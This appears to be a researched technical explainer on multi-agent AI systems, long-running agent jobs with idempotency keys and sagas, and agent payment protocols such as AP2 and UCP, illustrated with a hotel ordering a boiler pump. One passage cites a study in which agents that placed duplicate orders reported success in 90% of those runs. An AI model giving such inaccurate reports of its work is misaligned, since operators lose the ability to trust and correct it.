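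Teams of agents use more tokens than single agents because they do far more searching. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. The extra work produced better answers. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found them, but the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

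That comparison doesn't separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of using more tokens. Anthropic's own analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, suggests that tokens matter most, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, giving each side the same number of tokens for reasoning. It used three families of models and questions that require several linked facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better, except when the researchers made the context sufficiently difficult for the model to use.

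A team of agents can still be the best way to use a large token budget, because a single agent would fill its context window long before it had read everything. But a company that can use four times the tokens should also test how a single agent performs with the same number.

### Where several agents helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They tested five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents that never communicated, an orchestrator with workers, peers that debated, and a hybrid of the last two. They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for two of the sets). All the arrangements had the same tools and instructions and a similar token budget, averaging about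 4,800 tokens per attempt.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate, followed by the relative change for two of the team arrangements.

| Tasks | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
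| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Debating peers did best on web searches (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Averaged over all results, teams performed about as well as single agents (−0.3%). The results for software and command-line work are the least certain because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news about a merger while a second reads the companies' official filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

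The fixed budget of 4,800 tokens made this worse. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per attempt and a team with an orchestrator took 27.7, so the tokens available per turn fell from about 670 to about 170. Real research systems use many more tokens, which leaves more room for coordination. The study is therefore a better guide to the overhead of coordination than to what a team can achieve with more tokens.

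Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's records, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. The figure for independent agents is hard to interpret because those agents never communicate, and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

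Failure rates are easier to compare. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and teams with an orchestrator on 53.7%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, while teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents on average. The amplification figure also didn't help predict success once the researchers accounted for the other factors. An orchestrator that checks its workers' results can catch mistakes, but the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are weak evidence of how many.

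The paper suggests that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Debating peers were an exception, helping with office work even though a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of those tasks. Teams can also hurt below the cut-off. An orchestrator hurt command-line work, where a single agent scored 34.4%, and independent agents hurt web searches, where a single agent scored 31.8%. The evidence for the cut-off also weakens once the statistics account for there being only six sets of tasks. If the cut-off is even roughly right, though, fewer tasks will benefit from a team of this kind as models improve.

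There is no agreed best team size. Most of the comparison used teams of no more than four agents, but in a smaller test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, although total token use rose with every agent added.

### How teams fail

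Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined the records of seven multi-agent systems to find out what went wrong. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- **System design:** an agent disobeys the task description, repeats steps or loses the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent ignores what another has told it, or guesses when it should have asked.
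- **Verification:** no agent checks the result properly before the team finishes.

Six experts developed the categories by reading records of the systems' work. When different people labelled the same records, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a much larger set, for a total of 1,642 records, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The large set is therefore useful for finding common problems, but the exact share of each is less reliable. Two of the attempted fixes raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%.

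The categories don't show that teams fail more often than single agents, which can also repeat steps or disobey instructions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication problems only in unsuccessful runs, so it can't show how often successful teams have the same problems and recover.

The failures also change when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in Cemri and colleagues shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with private records have no shared history to lose, but they have other problems, such as failing to discover that another agent has the ability they need. For example, a hotel's agent that never learned of a repair firm's emergency service might tell the owner that no repair visit is possible before December. Some familiar mistakes also get worse,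 including changes to the scope of a job as it passes between agents.

### Cognition's objection and what became of it

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against building such systems. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) describes a hypothetical team of agents asked to copy the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent misunderstands its subtask and builds a background that looks like Super Mario, while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. Even if both agents receive the full original request, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing.

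Yan's explanation is that "Actions carry implicit decisions". A worker that writes code also chooses a style, a structure and a way to handle unusual cases, and it reports few of these choices. He concluded that each agent should see the complete record of the others' work, not just their messages. The simplest way to do this is to use only one agent and have another model compress its history when the task gets too long.

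The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Anthropic's post also says that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, such as most coding. Workers that only read can disagree without doing much harm, since the orchestrator sees both reports and can resolve the conflict. Conflicting decisions in code may go unnoticed until someone tries to run the parts together.

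*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Cognition had begun to use several agents itself. Its general rule is that one agent writes while others advise. In the most successful example, a separate agent reviews the code Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best without any of Devin's history, an exception to the advice to share everything. With a short context, it can concentrate on the code and question decisions that Devin took for granted. Devin then uses what it knows about the user's instructions to decide which reported bugs to fix.

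Cognition also lets a managing Devin give pieces of a large job to other Devins. This loosens the single-writer rule, and Yan says it took more work than expected. The managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context about the code, and wrote as if the other agents had information they had never been given. Yan still considers open networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Cognition sells Devin and bases these conclusions mainly on its own products, but it had good commercial reasons to make larger teams work.

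### The large teams of 2026

Several companies have still built large programs with many agents writing code at once. The agents wrote nearly all the code, but people did much to create the conditions that made this possible.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which agents with equal status claimed tasks in a shared file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task, but agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks didn't solve the deeper problem, which was that agents chose small, safe changes and left the difficult work undone.

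Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. In about a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor's engineers had chosen the goal and experimented extensively with the roles and instructions. According to *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), the browser proved that the approach could work but "fell far short of polished software".

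That second post describes a better test, in which Cursor's old and new systems rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. Using Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the hidden tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from better coordination, including a new system that can record and merge about 1,000 changes a second. Even so, two planners sometimes implemented the same concept in different ways with no information about each other, much as Yan had warned.

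Cursor usually assigns the strongest model to planning and cheaper ones to carrying out the plan. Different combinations of models produced similar quality at very different costs. In web searches, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This may be because a coding worker can follow a precise plan, while a search worker has to judge what it finds.

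Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They worked without an orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by saving a small file in a shared folder, and picked another if the task was already taken. After two weeks and nearly $20,000 in model costs, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, although it still relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one stage on some machines. The code it produced was slow, and adding features to the compiler often broke existing ones.

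InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that still needed human help. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that showed the agents whether they were making progress. He also gave some of them special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. Most importantly, he stepped in when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so each agent had different files and different bugs to work on.

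*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner was generally impressed with the result. Willison took from Lattner's review that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates coding.

The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents produced it in 11 days under a researcher's direction, while a specialised platform tracked which statements still needed a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one of which led the rest. They shared a general-purpose database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens and without human steering during the run.

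The second team, however, started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. It also used a newer model. These differences make it unclear how much of the gain in speed came from the larger team, but the run does show that 1,000 agents can work together for more than a day without a person directing them.

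### Which tasks to divide

These projects had a clear test of success. Lean rejects invalid proof steps, and a compiler can be tested on whether it builds programs correctly. Yan points out that most real software has no such test, because people also have to judge whether it is well designed and does what they wanted. Without such a test, a larger team of agents produces more work for someone to check.

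A task is worth dividing if its parts need little from each other and each result is much shorter than the material behind it. The heat-pump research qualifies because a worker can read fifty data sheets and return one table. Software qualifies when developers can define the boundaries between the parts in advance and test each part separately. Otherwise, it is safer to have one agent write all the code and a separate reviewer check it.

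The hotel needs only one agent to deal with the broken boiler pump, because most of the steps depend on each other. The stock checks could run in parallel, but a single agent can run them all at once. A second agent would be most useful just before payment, when it could compare the order with the manager's instruction without having seen the work that led to the order.

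## Scheduled and long-running work across several systems

The hotel manager wants the pump replaced and a confirmation the next day. The language model does not run in between. It has no clock and keeps no memory between requests, so ordinary software has to store the job and restart the model at the right time.

### What the program has to save

Suppose the manager types the instruction on Thursday 12 November 2026. By the afternoon, the agent has booked an engineer for the following Wednesday and tried to order the pump. The hotel's program might keep a record like this:

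```json
{"job": "harbour-pump",
 "goal": "Replace boiler pump, part at most 400 euros, confirm on 13 Nov",
 "steps": [
   {"do": "book_visit", "status": "done",
    "result": {"task": "t-8841", "start": "2026-11-18T09:00+01:00"},
    "compensate_with": "cancel_visit"},
   {"do": "place_order", "status": "unknown",
    "idempotency_key": "harbour-pump-order-1",
    "compensate_with": "cancel_order"}],
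 "wake_on": [
   {"clock": "2026-11-13T09:00+01:00"},
   {"event": "supplier reports dispatch"},
   {"message": "from the manager"}],
 "deadline": "2026-11-17T16:00+01:00"}
```

The entries under `wake_on` are triggers, which start the agent again. A trigger can be a time, an event in another system or a message from a person. When one fires, the program loads the record, gives the model the parts it needs and continues the loop. The agent uses no tokens while it waits. The deadline leaves a few hours to call off the engineer if the pump hasn't arrived.

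It is easy to start an agent on a schedule or when it receives a message, but starting it when an event happens in another company's system depends on that company's software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has callbacks for such events. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client still has to poll or hold a connection open, though MCP's working group on tasks and events plans to specify a standard callback.

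The order has the status "unknown", a third option alongside "done" and "failed". Long-running work needs it because a network failure can leave the agent unable to tell whether a request was carried out.

### An order that times out

The agent calls `place_order`, and after thirty seconds the connection closes without a reply. The request may never have reached the supplier, the supplier may have placed the order but the reply was lost, or the supplier's server may be slow and place the order a minute from now. The hotel's program gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the hotel may get two pumps for 772 euros, and the check against the 400-euro limit won't stop the second order because each order costs only 386 euros.

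A careful agent would check the supplier's list of orders before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works by giving nine models tasks in six simulated services, introducing faults and counting the actions that took effect. When only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. These are rates after a deliberate fault, so duplicates will be much rarer in ordinary use. But duplicates are hard to notice, since the agents reported success in 90% of the runs that produced one.

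Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose that in one case the order never arrived, and in another it will go through after a delay. Until the delay ends, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that eventually reorders in the first case will therefore also reorder in the second if the delay is longer than the agent waits. Waiting works only if the supplier guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a maximum of one hour led to the right result in only 84%.

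### The idempotency key

A request is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it arrives once or several times. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but ordering a pump isn't unless the client attaches an idempotency key, a unique string that the supplier stores with the order's outcome. If the same key arrives again, the supplier returns the first outcome instead of placing another order.

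```json
{"name": "place_order",
 "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3",
               "idempotency_key": "harbour-pump-order-1"}}
```

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work through the possible outcomes of a retry. For the pump, they come to this:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never took effect | 1 pump | 1 pump | 0 pumps |
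| It is still in progress | 1 pump | 2 pumps | 1 pump |
| It went through, but the order isn't visible yet | 1 pump | 2 pumps | 1 pump |

Without a key, a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later, and an empty order list doesn't prove this.

MCP doesn't provide such a key, so the supplier has to give the tool an input for one. A server can label a tool as idempotent, but nothing in the protocol verifies the label, as Munjal pointed out in a talk at an MCP developer conference in India.

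When Li added a key input to every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reused the original key in 432 retries after delayed requests, and none of them produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Having code create and attach the key is safer than leaving this to the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and mentioned an extra, invalid one. The model used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so the result is more a warning about wording than a measure of what the models can do.

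The hotel's developer also has to know the rules for using keys. Ripple, a financial technology company, documents an API that handles a repeated key by returning the stored answer if the first request succeeded, or a message to try later if it is still in progress. The API rejects a repeated key if the request's contents have changed. Keys can also expire. If a supplier keeps them for 24 hours, and the hotel's program crashes on Thursday and resumes on Monday, the old key no longer prevents a second order.

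A phone call to the supplier is then the best option. In Li's tests, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of the faulty cases where they could not check for themselves. They produced fewer duplicates in those cases (13%) than when they could check (28% to 31%), because the operator knew the outcome, while the check could mislead the models.

### Cancelling the visit with a saga

Say the agent resends the order with its key, and the supplier replies that it has sold its last pump. No other supplier has one, but the engineer is still coming on Wednesday. If the visit and the order were in one database, a transaction could cancel everything together, but they belong to different companies, and neither company will lock its records for days while the other decides.

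In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed a similar problem in databases, where long transactions held on to resources and delayed short ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately. If the sequence can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to repair what it has already done. For steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ* with compensations *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, if *Tⱼ* fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, from *Cⱼ*₋₁ to *C*₁.

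| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Book the engineer | Cancel the visit |
| *T*₂ | Order the pump | Cancel the order or return the pump |
| *T*₃ | Email guests about the hot water | Send a correction |

If *T*₂ fails, the program cancels the visit. It must first confirm that *T*₂ failed, because if it cancels while the order's status is unknown, a pump may arrive with nobody to fit it.

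Compensation also differs from a database rollback, which leaves no trace of the change. The repair firm may charge for a late cancellation, and another customer who wanted that slot has already gone elsewhere. Someone has to pay to return a shipped pump. Guests who have read the email may have changed their plans before the correction arrives. It therefore makes sense to put easily cancelled steps first and irreversible ones last.

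*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces this order. The software makes bookings immediately, because the agent needs the real confirmation to continue, and cancels them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds emails until the rest of the task has succeeded and reports them to the agent as queued. In a test, it blocked all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This result depends on developers classifying every tool correctly, because a mislabeled email tool would send immediately.

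### Resuming after a crash

The hotel's own server can fail too, for example just after booking the visit. Durable-execution software protects against this by logging the result of every finished step. After a crash, it runs the program again from the start but takes the results of finished steps from the log. When the program reaches `book_visit`, it gets the existing appointment instead of sending the repair firm a second request.

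This works if the program takes the same path each time, but a language model may not. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which agents made different tool calls after the software restored an earlier state, and checks for duplicates didn't catch them. If the hotel's agent chose one supplier before the crash and another afterwards, the idempotency key wouldn't help, because the second supplier would have no record of it.

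The program therefore has to log the model's choices as well as the results of its tool calls. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this, restoring earlier model outputs from the log without calling the model again. The program can still crash after sending a request but before logging the reply, so it should save the exact request, including its key, before sending it. After a restart, it can then send the same request again.

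Recomputing the key is riskier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the action, its inputs and a time period. If the model rewords a delivery note from "leave at reception" to "deliver to reception", the key changes too, and the supplier will treat the retry as a new order.

Sometimes the model should choose differently, for instance because the first supplier is too slow. ACRFence uses a small model to compare each new irreversible call with the recorded ones, so that the software can distinguish a repeat from a deliberate change. Before ordering the pump from another supplier, the agent should cancel the first order.

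### The Tasks extension

Some tool calls take hours even when nothing goes wrong. A supplier's employee may have to approve each new customer's order, for example. With MCP's Tasks extension, the server can answer `place_order` with a reference to the unfinished job:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "task",
            "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
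            "status": "working",
            "createdAt": "2026-11-12T14:05:00Z",
            "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-11-12T14:05:00Z",
            "ttlMs": 86400000,
            "pollIntervalMs": 60000}}
```

The client declares in its request that it supports tasks, and the server decides whether to create one. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to store the task before returning its identifier, so the client can look it up immediately, even after a restart. Here the server suggests that the client check the task once a minute with `tasks/get`, and it may discard the task after 24 hours. If the server needs an answer from the manager, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question in its next reply. The client answers with `tasks/update`. The other states are `completed`, `failed` and `cancelled`.

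The `failed` status covers only protocol errors. A tool error such as "out of stock" ends the task as `completed`, with `isError` set to true in the result, so a program that checks only the status would record a successful order. The server may also finish a task after the client has asked to cancel it. The specification allows the client to forget the task as soon as it has made that request, but for an order it would be wiser to keep checking.

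The previous version was more cumbersome because a client had to stop polling and open a blocking connection to answer a question (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). It also let clients list their tasks, which the new version doesn't, because without sessions a server has no natural way to restrict the list to one client's tasks. If the network loses the reply that contains the task identifier, the hotel's program therefore can't find the task and again doesn't know whether it has ordered the pump. The program still needs the idempotency key, even with the Tasks extension.

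### Tests of transactions for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to agents. It has a language model write a complete plan, pairs every step with a compensation and uses separate agents to check the results. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves planning to the agent and handles recovery in ordinary code. It logs each tool call. If a call fails, it tries again, looks for an alternative tool and, if neither works, compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order. An MCP server's owner can name the compensation in the tool's description, so that `book_flight` points to `cancel_flight`.

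Perera and colleagues added three tests with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Test | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the others | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

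Three runs are very few, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could use it. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed the flight test. RAC also assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects, which is dangerous if the tool sends emails.

In their tests on the telecom problems of an existing customer-service benchmark, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of cases and RAC in 99%. But success doesn't necessarily mean the agent did the job, because the benchmark also accepts an agent that declines it and leaves nothing half done. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the cases, while RAC completed 99%. SagaLLM also used more tokens, 176,000 per case compared with RAC's 100,000.

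Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and made 30% of tool calls go wrong, far more than would in a real service. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leftover effects, while six other methods finished 0% to 7%. A simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the steps finished 53%, only one task fewer out of 30. Atomix therefore had no clear advantage over replay for recovery alone. The stronger reason to use it is that it can hold back emails and keep parallel agents from interfering with each other.

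*Cordon* (2026) goes further and holds back all outside effects until it has validated the whole task. This would suit a batch of emails but would be awkward for the pump, because someone else might take the engineer's slot or buy the last pump during the wait. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which surveys such systems, finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached other companies.

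### Finding a time and keeping it

The engineer's visit has to come after the pump arrives, fit the firm's calendars and avoid the hours when guests shower. If all the calendars are in one place, ordinary code can list every possible slot, and the model only has to translate "not while guests are showering" into specific hours.

Finding a meeting time gets harder with more people. *MASBench* (2026) divides five days into 720 ten-minute units and asks agents to find a 20-minute meeting that suits everyone. If each calendar were busy 45% of the time at random, the chance that a given unit was free for everyone would be about 17% (0.55³) with three people and about 3% with six. In *CalBench* (2026), the agents keep their calendars private, as two companies would. The benchmark compares their agreement with the best one a planner with access to every calendar could find.

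In one scheduling problem from the planning benchmark REALM-Bench, a family has to collect relatives from the airport and cook a turkey in time for dinner at six, and then one flight is delayed by three hours. When Chang and Geng tried it in March 2025, Claude 3.7 left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive, cut the time for side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30. In the 2026 tests by Perera and colleagues, a plain agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problem in all three runs, using about 24,000 tokens each time. The two papers may not have judged the schedules equally strictly, but the problem no longer seems to require special software.

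A correct schedule can still fail if someone else takes the slot. Suppose two hotels' agents both check the repair firm's calendar for Wednesday at nine, find it free, and book it. To prevent this, the calendar has to check and book in a single operation and reject the later request, or hold the slot for a few minutes while the agent decides. Locking the calendar during each call isn't enough, because the second agent can still read it between the first agent's check and booking. Tests can easily miss this problem. For example, the meeting agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reads a fixed set of calendar data, so nobody can take a slot between its check and its invitation.

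*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of conflict among coding agents. On one task, running the agents in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the result was wrong. Once the planner identified which agents depended on each other's changes, the parallel run was correct and still 1.23 times as fast as running them one by one.

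Time zones cause mistakes that are harder to notice. The repair firm's appointment in the section on A2A gave the start as "09:00" without a zone. If the firm's software uses UTC, the international reference time, the engineer will come at ten in Paris or Berlin. A daily check can also shift if the agent schedules it 24 hours after the last one. In most of Europe the clocks went back on 25 October 2026, so 24 hours after nine o'clock on the 24th was eight o'clock on the 25th. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests language models on such calculations and takes the correct answers from standard time-zone software. An agent can call the same software instead of doing the arithmetic itself. To work out a deadline of "nine working days", it also needs a separate source for regional holidays, which the benchmark leaves out.

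### Fixed workflows and free planning

A developer can write the whole pump job as a fixed workflow and use a model only for particular steps, such as reading a supplier's reply. Every step then has a known key, deadline and compensation, and a crashed run is easy to resume. But Chang and Geng point out that predefined workflows adapt poorly to unforeseen events. If the supplier offers an equivalent pump with another part number, a workflow without a branch for that case will stop.

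An agent that plans freely can write a full plan in advance or choose one step at a time. A full plan saves tokens if it holds, but if it fails, the agent may replan repeatedly. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in a test with permanently broken machines, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. RAC's agent chose one step at a time and did better, but it also had ordinary code to handle its errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning style.

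Mraz and colleagues argue that a model may make the plans, but any guarantees have to come from predictable code. The hotel can divide the job this way. The agent can search for suppliers, compare the replacement pump's data sheet with the old one and negotiate another date with the repair firm. The order always goes through the same short piece of code, which checks the price, saves the key, sends the request and cancels the visit if there is no pump by the deadline.

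## Buying and paying through agents

The hotel's code can block payments over 400 euros, but neither the supplier nor the card company can see that check. When an order arrives from the hotel's agent, they don't know what, if anything, the manager authorised.

### What a click on "buy" proves

When a person buys a pump online, the shop shows the item and the total, and the person picks a card and clicks "buy". The click is evidence that someone chose this item at this price. If the bank has doubts, it can send a code to the customer's phone.

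The introduction to AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, lists three questions that arise when an agent places the order instead. The first is whether the manager authorized this particular purchase. The second is whether the order accurately reflects the manager's request, since the model may have misunderstood it or invented a detail about the pump. The third is who is liable if the order is wrong, which could be the hotel, the agent's developer, the supplier or the bank.

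AP2 deals with authorisation and leaves the shopping to other protocols. One of these, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), covers a purchase from product search to the return of a faulty item.

### Opening a checkout

Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. As Handa and Gupta explain in *Under the Hood* (2026), a shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, much like an A2A agent card. The supplier's profile lists its payment methods and the functions it supports, such as catalogue search, checkout and order tracking. The hotel's agent also has a profile, and includes the profile's address in every request. The supplier compares the two profiles and uses the functions they have in common, in the newest version both support. According to UCP's documentation, the agent doesn't have to register first, and the messages can travel as ordinary web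 requests or through MCP or A2A.

The agent searches the catalogue for P-2560 and opens a checkout. Its status is `incomplete` at first, because the supplier can't work out the shipping without an address. Once the agent has added one, the supplier returns something like this (shortened):

```json
{"id": "chk_5521",
 "status": "ready_for_complete",
 "currency": "EUR",
 "line_items": [
   {"id": "li_1", "quantity": 1,
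    "item": {"id": "P-2560", "title": "Circulation pump",
             "price": 36200}}],
 "totals": [
   {"type": "subtotal", "amount": 36200},
   {"type": "fulfillment", "amount": 2400},
   {"type": "total", "amount": 38600}],
 "ap2": {"merchant_authorization": "<the supplier's signature>"}}
```

Amounts are in cents, so the pump costs 362 euros, shipping 24 and the whole order 386. The status shows that the agent can now submit the order. A third status, `requires_escalation`, means that a person, here the manager, has to finish on the shop's own website, even if the agent has followed the protocol perfectly. Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, tells developers to send the buyer to a link in the checkout when this happens.

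The signature at the end comes from UCP's optional *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects UCP to AP2. It covers the rest of the checkout, so if anyone changes the total to 396 euros, the signature no longer matches. The extension requires the agent's program to verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user. Once both sides agree to use the extension, neither can fall back to an ordinary checkout, and the supplier must reject any order that arrives without a mandate.

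### Open and closed mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Version 0.2 of AP2 has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, applying to one finished checkout.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | One P-2560 from either of two suppliers | At most 400 euros |
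| Closed | The signed checkout `chk_5521` | 386 euros to this supplier |
| Who checks it | The supplier | The company that holds the card details, and the supplier's payment processor |

If the manager is at the screen, the agent needs only the closed mandates. The manager reviews the final checkout and approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job in this case. Open mandates are for purchases made while the manager is away, such as an order the agent places at midnight when a supplier restocks.

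The agent drafts the open mandates, and a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app on the manager's phone, displays them and collects the approval. This part has to be ordinary code with no language model in it. The open payment mandate for the pump could contain the following:

```json
{"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000},
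   {"type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id":
      "<hash of the open checkout mandate>"}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": "<the agent's public key>"},
 "exp": 1794556800}
```

A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anything in the document changes. The hash here ties the 400-euro limit to the pump, so nobody can use the mandate to pay for something else. The agent's public key stops other programs from using the mandate, and the last line makes it expire at 9 a.m. on 13 November.

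When the agent finds the 386-euro offer, its code signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each containing the hash of the supplier's signed checkout. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the hotel's card details. The credential provider compares 38,600 with 40,000 and releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number. The agent passes the token to the supplier with the checkout mandates. The supplier checks the goods, its payment processor checks the payment mandate again, and both return signed receipts.

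Now suppose the second supplier charges 391 euros for the pump and 24 for shipping, or 415 in total. This arguably fits the manager's instruction to pay at most 400 euros for the part, but it exceeds the mandate's limit, which applies to the whole payment. The credential provider has to refuse the token, however well the model's output justifies the offer, and the agent has to request a new mandate from the manager.

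AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but uses 100.50 for a dollar amount in one example. A developer who followed that example and wrote 400 to mean 400 euros would set a limit of four euros.

Every entry in the mandate must be filled, and every item in the order must match an entry, so a supplier can't add an extended warranty to the pump. Matching is harder when entries overlap. If the hotel authorises one seal of type A or B and another of type B or C, an order for an A and a B is valid. But a program that assigned the B to the first entry couldn't match the A to the second, and would reject the order. AP2's suggested method is therefore a standard maximum-flow calculation, which finds a complete match whenever one exists.

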